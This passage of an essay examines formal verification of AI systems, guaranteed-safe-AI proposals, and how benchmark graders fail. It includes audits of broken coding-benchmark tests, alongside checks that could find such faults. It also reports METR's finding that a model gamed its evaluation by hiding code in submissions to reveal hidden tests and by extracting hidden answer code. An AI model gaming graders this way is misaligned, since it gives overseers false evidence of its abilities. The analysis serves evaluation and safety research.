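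They conclude that developers should build models from components with proven properties and make sure every model halts. A halting model also allows output filtering. The judge checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless standard answer that the judge accepts. The combined system is then aligned by construction, but only according to the judge. If the judge is a set of unit tests with gaps, the filter lets through everything the tests miss.

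The claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable needs a further condition. For example, a program can take a number n, simulate another program P for n steps, and give a bad output if P has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but whether it ever gives a bad output is undecidable. Two-counter automata that make one move per event have the same problem.

The inputs must therefore also have a limited length, as in Melo and colleagues' example of a neural network that reads L bits. A checker can then try all 2ᴸ inputs. For L = 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ inputs, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is decidable but "not necessarily tractable".

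They also propose a utility function R(s) − C(t), where the cost C(t) grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. For example, if rewards never exceed 1 and the cost at step t is 0.01 × e^(0.01t), continuing past step 461 can't be worthwhile. This gives an agent a reason to stop but guarantees halting only if the agent maximises the utility function well. A step counter that switches the system off halts it regardless of how well training worked.

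### Proofs relative to a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also proposes a research programme for building AI systems with guarantees. The programme combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces evidence that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The evidence could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

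Undecidability isn't an obstacle to this approach in principle, because developers can discard any AI system for which they find no proof, so the verifier doesn't have to classify every possible system. Finding a proof may be very difficult, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one. They hope that AI systems trained only on mathematics and computer science can do much of the search for proofs.

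A more serious objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A strong guarantee over many steps therefore requires a very accurate model. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001.

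They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the system only needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's model may also be impossible for people to understand.

The specification can be wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which usually tracks harm may stop tracking it once a system optimises for that measure. They reply that most approaches to AI safety require people to specify what they want in some form, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This is a fair reply to supporters of other approaches, but proving that a system meets a flawed specification still doesn't show that it avoids harm.

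### How graders fail in practice

Recent audits of coding benchmarks show what goes wrong when programs do the grading. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened for faulty tests. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks:

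- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task asked for Python type hints to appear in diagrams, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. A correct solution that used a different name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One description covered a single missing root in a mathematical function, while the tests covered two other issues as well.
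- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

Training on such tests would punish correct solutions and reward knowledge of the original fix. In one task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

The February audit was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass, because it covered only tasks that a model often failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, started with all 731 public tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation to use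 it.

Some of these tests let incomplete fixes pass. The agent review identified this as the main fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers identified it as the main fault in about 69 (9.4%). In these cases, a submission can earn the reward without doing the task.

Models can also attack the grader directly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends heavily on how one scores such runs:

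| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust measurements. It also says that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

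All three investigations concern graders used for evaluation, so their percentages don't show how often training rewards are wrong. But the same kind of fault does more damage in training, because the model learns from it.

### Ordinary mistakes and finite checks

None of these failures traces to undecidability. They come from incomplete descriptions, gaps in the tests and poorly protected files, and a finite check could have found each kind. The following checks are illustrations, not the methods the auditors used:

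| Fault | A check that could find it |
|---|---|
| The tests require a name that the description doesn't mention. | Compare the names the tests import with those in the description and the old code. |
| The tests cover additional features. | Write a fix for the described problem only, and run the tests on it. |
| The tests let incomplete fixes pass. | Delete parts of the original fix one at a time, and see whether the tests still pass. |
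| The model can reach the expected answer. | Try to read the answer with the model's own access rights. |

This evidence is biased, though. Any observed failure happened in a finite run, so a long enough search would have found it. Undecidability therefore never explains why a particular exploit exists. It only limits what people can conclude from a search that finds nothing. An incident record full of ordinary mistakes is a good reason to fix them first, but it isn't evidence that a developer can certify a grader as free of exploits.

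When a search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how the search was done. Suppose a function passes 3,000 random tests. If it failed on at least 0.1% of inputs, it would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But if it fails on only a single 64-bit number, 3,000 random tests have about one chance in six quadrillion of finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10 and place random tests at level 3. Higher levels include automated tools that choose better tests using the system's responses and, further up the scale, its internal states. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. These require a known bound on how much the search has left uncovered, a proven limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that people can read and check.

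An exhaustive search up to a fixed length finds every exploit within that length. An agent with four actions has about 17 million possible action sequences of length 12, which a computer can check in a deterministic environment. At length 30, it has more than 10¹⁸. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ possible four-token outputs. If the reward comes from a finite machine and the environment is small, the search remains feasible at any length because it can merge all runs that reach the same machine state and environment state. If the grader is an arbitrary program, the search can't safely merge runs, because they may differ in a detail that affects the reward only much later.

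A designer can also add a finite automaton that withholds the reward after any attempt to open the hidden test files. As with pushdown reward machines, the designer can know without analysing the original specification, here the tests, that this blocks every run with a detected attempt. The remaining weakness is that the labelling function has to recognise every such attempt. If it monitored only the agent's own commands, it could miss an exploit like the one METR found, where the model hid the code in a submission for the grader to run.
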